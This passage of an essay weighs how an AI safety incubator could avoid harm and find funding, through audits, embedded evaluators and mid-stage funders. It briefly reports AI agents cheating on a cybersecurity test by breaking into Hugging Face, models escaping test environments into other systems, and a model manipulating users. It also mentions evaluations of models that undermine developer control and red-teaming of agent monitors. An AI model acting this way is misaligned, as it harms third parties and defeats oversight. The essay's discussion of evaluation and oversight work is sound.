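Even rare harmful organisations can also make a portfolio harmful overall. Imagine a hundred organisations, of which ten do 100 units of good each and one does 10,000 units of harm. The portfolio does 9,000 units of net harm, although the other 99 organisations do none. A programme that had started twenty such organisations would have an 82% chance of having started no harmful ones, and its record would then look excellent. CE's experience that harm is rare is therefore weaker evidence for a safety incubator than one might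 hope.

The benefits might be as extreme as the harms. A single group whose method prevented a catastrophe could outweigh many failures, and an incubator that refused every risky project would miss it. An1lam suggested that funders aim for a portfolio that does good on balance, but they would still need some idea of the greatest harm they could cause.

### Small groups, charters and selective publishing

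Hobbhahn's main reply is that most new organisations are too small to do much damage. He estimated in 2023 that anyone with less than about $50 million could not train a model close to the frontier. This is a good argument that an incubator won't accidentally produce another OpenAI, at least not right away. It is weaker for ideas and software, which don't require training a large model. Ronak Mehta spent about $30,000 on computing to make existing models much better at machine-learning research tasks. He probably didn't speed up AI companies, which were building similar tools, but a limit based on training costs would not have caught his project.

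For research with side effects, Hobbhahn suggested estimating how much each result helps safety and how much it helps capabilities, asking trusted outsiders to check, and then deciding what to share and with whom. Most of this takes little effort, but a young group also needs to impress funders. If it keeps its most impressive result private, it may appear to have achieved nothing, and an incubator that counts conference papers will penalise it.

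He also wanted funders to choose leaders with a record of caring about safety for the right reasons, and agendas not too closely tied to capabilities. The OpenAI grant suggests that the second condition matters more. OpenAI met the first, since Open Philanthropy described its leadership as "highly value-aligned with us", but it mostly worked on advancing AI, so it could hardly have met the second.

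Catalyze Impact adopted both kinds of check when a reader of its plan asked how it would avoid starting organisations that ended up speeding up AI. Bos said it would select people who cared about impact and shared its values. It would also help founders write a charter that made it legally harder to abandon their purpose, choose a suitable legal structure, and vet investors and board members. These are sensible precautions against an organisation's gradual drift, but they would not have stopped Mechanize, because a charter binds the organisation and Mechanize's founders left their previous organisation to start it.

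### Closing projects early

One reader of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's retrospective, who had previously warned about accidental harm, accepted that an incubator can't prevent every harm and cared more about being able to stop harmful projects, except those that would do very large harm from the beginning. The reader added that founders deciding whether to close are more likely to listen to an adviser they work with closely. This favours an incubator, whose staff know the founders much better than a funder who reads an application does.

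Funders can limit the risk more crudely by giving money for a few months at a time. The project's organisers found that funders often preferred a short grant with frequent checkpoints, and the panel for its fellowship made such offers. Some funders would take more risk if the founders were unusually alert to possible harm, had trusted advisers, and tested risky steps on a small, temporary scale.

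Checkpoints depend on someone being willing to close a project, which is difficult even when there is no danger. Savoie has said that if CE started six charities, closing the worst two after two years and moving their staff and money to the best two would do far more good. That would have been about double AIM's closure rate at the time, and he thought founders still kept weak projects going too long. A research group can more easily convince itself that results are close, because it has no cost-effectiveness estimate to check that belief against.

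A funder's power to close an organisation also lasts only as long as the organisation needs its money. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews of OpenAI every year and a fuller one after three years, when it would ask whether OpenAI was a positive force or was becoming one. A negative review could have ended the grant, but by then OpenAI was attracting much larger investors. The organisations able to do the most harm are often those that have outgrown their first funder, so stopping half of the harm, as in the example, may be optimistic for them.

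The opposite risk is closing a good project. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an EA Forum post, argues that a project with a 20% chance of success may be worth continuing if success would be transformative. It names AI safety among the fields where expertise and relationships develop slowly, so such projects can look like failures for years.

If the checkpoints in the example stop half the harm, but reviewers also close the one successful organisation a quarter of the time, before it has done any good, the break-even harm falls from 67 to 50. If they wrongly close it half the time, the break-even harm is 33, the same as without checkpoints. So checkpoints help only if reviewers can tell a harmful project from a slow one.

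Short grants also discourage exploratory research, which is why the critic of Catalyze's plan wanted two years of guaranteed money. Reviewers won't see the projects that researchers avoided for this reason.

A funder could reduce the conflict by reviewing safety and progress on different schedules. Every few months, outside reviewers would assess only whether the group's work could do harm, and they could stop a particular experiment or publication without cutting anyone's pay. The funder would judge the results after two years. This would protect slow research while still letting reviewers catch the dangers they can foresee. It would be expensive, since two years for a group of five would cost $1 million to $3 million at Hobbhahn's rates.

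## Who uses the research and who pays for it

A research group with two years of guaranteed funding still needs a funder for the third. CE's charities need new funding sooner, when their seed grants run out after about a year. Some keep going because other people use their work and can tell whether it helps.

### How a charity gets past its first year

A charity's users can refuse what it offers, so its founders find out within months whether anybody wants the service. Mothers can leave a kangaroo-care ward, and kiln workers can go back to stacking bricks the old way. If the service works, a government may adopt it. A country that enforces its own limit on lead in paint needs little more help from the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which can move on to the next country. Evaluators such as GiveWell check charities' results and direct donors' money to those with good ones.

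Governments and evaluators usually get involved late, though. Savoie described this funding gap in his 2023 advice to would-be incubators. A typical charity might need $150,000 for its first year, $250,000 for its second and $400,000 for its third, and about $2 million in total for years two to five. GiveWell did not name a charity as a top charity if it could use only $1 million a year, and governments rarely considered projects so young. He thought the same donors paid for the first year and the later ones, but that the first year cost them little.

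CE was starting about ten charities a year at the time. If all had survived, donors would have needed to give $1.5 million a year in seed grants and about $20 million a year to the 40 charities in their second to fifth years. D-Prize, which gives new organisations $20,000 each, also found that the organisations it funded struggled most in those middle years. In mental health, CE had promising ideas and willing founders but doubted that anyone would fund the charities after the seed stage, so it helped launch a group of donors, the Mental Health Funders Circle, to improve their chances of getting later funding.

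An AI safety incubator would face higher costs. At Marius Hobbhahn's rates, a group of five needs $2 million to $6 million for the same four years, even if it never grows. No equivalent of GiveWell will recommend the group to donors, so its chances of funding depend on who wants its research, which varies greatly by type of research.

### Evaluations and audits

In 2023 there was arguably no clear demand for technical AI safety research. There is now clear demand for evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, and for audits, which check whether a company manages risks as it claims to.

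Some of the demand now comes from a legal requirement. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it was the first state to mandate independent safety audits of the most advanced models. From January 2028, developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

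The market for these audits is small, because perhaps ten companies build such models and earn that much. If each paid its auditor $3 million a year, the largest fine for a repeat violation, auditors would earn $30 million a year in total. The fines alone wouldn't make companies pay more than that, but companies may well do so to protect their reputations.

Research groups may not get most of the audit work, either. Latham & Watkins calls the audit a compliance audit, which suggests that auditors would check whether a company did what it promised. Accountants and consultants already do this in other industries. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI has hardly any of these, so whoever writes them could have a lot of influence.

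One candidate is AVERI, an auditing organisation that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's framework, which has four levels of assurance, and its pilot with Google DeepMind. Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts in the pilot, which matters because a company that knows them can train its model to pass. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) put the time for building enough auditing expertise at about a year and a half from the signing of the Illinois law. An incubator that began in 2027 would probably be too late for the first audits.

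Regulators want evaluations too, but they can't always pay for them. The EU AI Office was due to gain binding powers over advanced AI in August 2026, but it lacked the capacity to test for some of the risks. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the charity gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, another non-profit, to develop tests that the Office would use to check whether models manipulate people.

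FAR.AI had already shown that such a test can change a company's behaviour. It found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although the model refused when asked directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Safety research rarely produces evidence closer to that behind the kiln charity, because FAR.AI measured a fault, told the only organisation that could fix it, and could measure the change. But nobody knows how much harm the change prevented.

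### Evaluators inside the companies

Two sets of incidents in 2026 increased demand from AI companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped test environments and got into other organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Both companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on using outside auditors or evaluators.

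Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the finished version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also depend on how a company uses a model internally and whether its monitoring works, which evaluators can see only from inside the company.

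Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. In October, it described its arrangements with METR and SecureBio in *An update on independent evaluators*. In November, OpenAI announced its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and its safety practices | Six staff with access like an employee's, who can publish without approval, apart from narrow redactions |
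| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model behaviour, including attempts to provoke failures | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
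| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks without payment |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

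OpenAI's programme is narrower. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and won't let Transluce publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but he thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

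OpenAI wants Transluce's findings, or at least wants the public to know that somebody is looking, but a founder can't pay salaries from six weeks of unpaid work. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI haven't settled the details. The companies could also end these programmes at any time, which they can't do with the audits in Illinois.

The work has gone mostly to organisations that were already well known. AVERI got its pilot within eight months of launching, but few founders have Brundage's history at OpenAI. Companies also have good reason to prefer evaluators with a track record, because they are handing over unreleased models and trade secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company would worry more about the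 security of two founders three months out of an incubator.

Still, the established evaluators can't do everything. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organization was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. This suggests there is room for another evaluator, but a new group would be trying to hire the same people. An incubator might do better with subjects that METR doesn't cover, such as manipulation, where the necessary experts may be psychologists who would never have applied to METR.

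### Tools that companies buy

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn predicted a large market for products that help companies understand their models. He pointed out that there are many more venture capitalists than donors. Venture capitalists would expect a product eventually, so he advised founders to be honest about their goals and to check that the investors' plans were compatible.

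Goodfire, which sells a platform for studying what happens inside models, is the best evidence that he was right. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. At least half a dozen venture funds now look for companies that make AI safer. Research groups are also developing products. Apollo is developing Watcher, a monitoring tool, and Transluce is developing Docent, which helps people analyse how AI agents behave.

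Paying customers give founders much the same information as a charity's users do. If a tool doesn't help, companies stop buying it, whatever a funder thinks of the idea. But an AI company can often build a tool itself, as Coordinal discovered. A business that depends on sales may also shift towards making AI more useful instead of safer. Tools can still be a reasonable choice for an incubator, but their founders have other sources of support, including Y Combinator and the safety investors, so a programme modelled on CE would probably help them less.

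### Alignment research without a ready user

Some alignment researchers study how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do, or how to keep a future system's aims the same as it becomes more capable. Almost no organization could use the results. A hospital in Kano can start kangaroo care next month, but only a company that trains advanced models could adopt a new training method, and there are perhaps ten of those. Each has its own researchers with their own ideas, and several are racing one another, which gives them a reason to put off anything that slows training.

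An outside group could go years without finding out that its research is wrong, or without having any influence even if it is right. A health charity's donors can see whether its wards are empty, but an alignment group's donors have to judge the research themselves or ask someone who can. In practice, the funder acts as both the user and the evaluator.

Now that evaluators have new access to AI companies' systems, the companies can use some of this research. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training rewards models for undermining control and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These were fairly abstract questions a few years ago. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses, which the companies could then fix. Research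 that finds faults in present systems now has something like a customer, while research on preventing faults in systems that don't exist yet depends on grants.

### Who pays after the first grant

In 2023 very few people made those grants. Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy's only specialist in technical AI safety grants, said she set a higher bar for new organisations partly because of her team's limited capacity. She had spent her first months on researchers who lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and she held off on open calls for proposals because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. Her team also had no settled policy on starting research organisations, so each request took a lot of thought.

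Other funders weren't much of an alternative. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in the same discussion that even if the fund doubled its fundraising, it would probably favour independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations. The manager had the impression that smaller institutions either saved their money, deferred to Open Philanthropy or chose obviously safe projects. A founder whom Cotra turned down, or had no time to consider, would have had trouble finding a funder who had judged the project independently.

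Funders have since become more active. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, called for technical AI safety proposals, including requests to start new research organisations, and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million per project. Government funding matters most for research without a ready user, because a government can pay for work that no company would buy. But project grants don't cover a group's costs between projects.

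The amount an organisation can raise in its second year varies widely. METR became independent in December 2023. Ten months later, *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, its share of a $38 million collaboration with the research institute RAND. That is more than eight times what Savoie thought a charity needs for years two to five. But METR wasn't a typical second-year organisation. It had already spent what it called an incubation period inside the Alignment Research Center, so donors were backing a team with a track record.

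Ronak Mehta unsuccessfully asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million when Coordinal was a little over a year old. Most organisations from Catalyze's pilot had raised far less than that. Founders Pledge made five AI grants in the first half of 2026, averaging about $233,000. That is close to a charity's second-year budget, but the grants went to organisations with established work and mostly paid for specific tasks.

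Leading AI safety organisations have plenty of money. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, slightly more than the $68 million that AIM's 50-odd charities have raised since 2018. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. METR's commitments may cover several years. Even so, AI safety seems to have enough money to support dozens of groups through Savoie's difficult years, but funders concentrate it on organisations they already trust.

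CE addressed a similar problem by building a circle of later-stage funders. That could work in AI safety, though members would be harder to find, because each would need the expertise to read a group's papers or an adviser who has it. The likely advisers are often busy, employed by an AI company, or friends of the founders.

### What dependence does to independence

An organisation with one large funder has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Epoch's listed grants from Coefficient Giving since March 2025 total about $34.6 million, two-thirds of it from the October grant. These grants are not evidence that the funder has influenced Epoch's conclusions. They are more likely to affect what people propose, because researchers soon learn which subjects interest their funder. If several groups share the same funder, they may all neglect the same questions.

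Funders can have interests of their own. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports much of Coefficient Giving's work, has confirmed that his foundation holds shares in Anthropic, from which he says he gets no personal benefit. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleged in September 2026 that this money compromised METR's reviews of Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the accusation without checking it. METR's list of supporters includes neither Coefficient Giving nor the foundation, though the list is incomplete. The concern would be fair for any evaluator that does take the money, since the foundation has more to give away when Anthropic does well, but this is a much weaker incentive than being paid by Anthropic.

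METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses significant free access to their models. Transluce also refused payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing. These policies remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluators still depend on access, which a company can refuse next time if it dislikes the report. Reuters noted that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers and had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

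Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed one man's account of a climate of fear. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

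Evaluators that accept payment from the laboratories they assess have a conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer still hires the auditor. Losing one client over a critical report would do little harm to an accounting firm with a thousand clients, but an AI auditor with ten possible clients would lose a tenth of its market. The other nine would probably hear about the report and might avoid hiring that auditor.

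Publishing the terms at least lets readers see where evidence is missing. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, and Transluce plans to list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But an evaluator gets terms like these by being able to refuse worse ones. METR can refuse because donors have committed $71 million whether or not Anthropic likes its reports. A founder in their second year, with one pilot and six months of money left, would find it much harder to refuse a bad contract. An incubator that wants to produce independent evaluators would need to arrange mid-stage funding for them before they negotiate with a laboratory.
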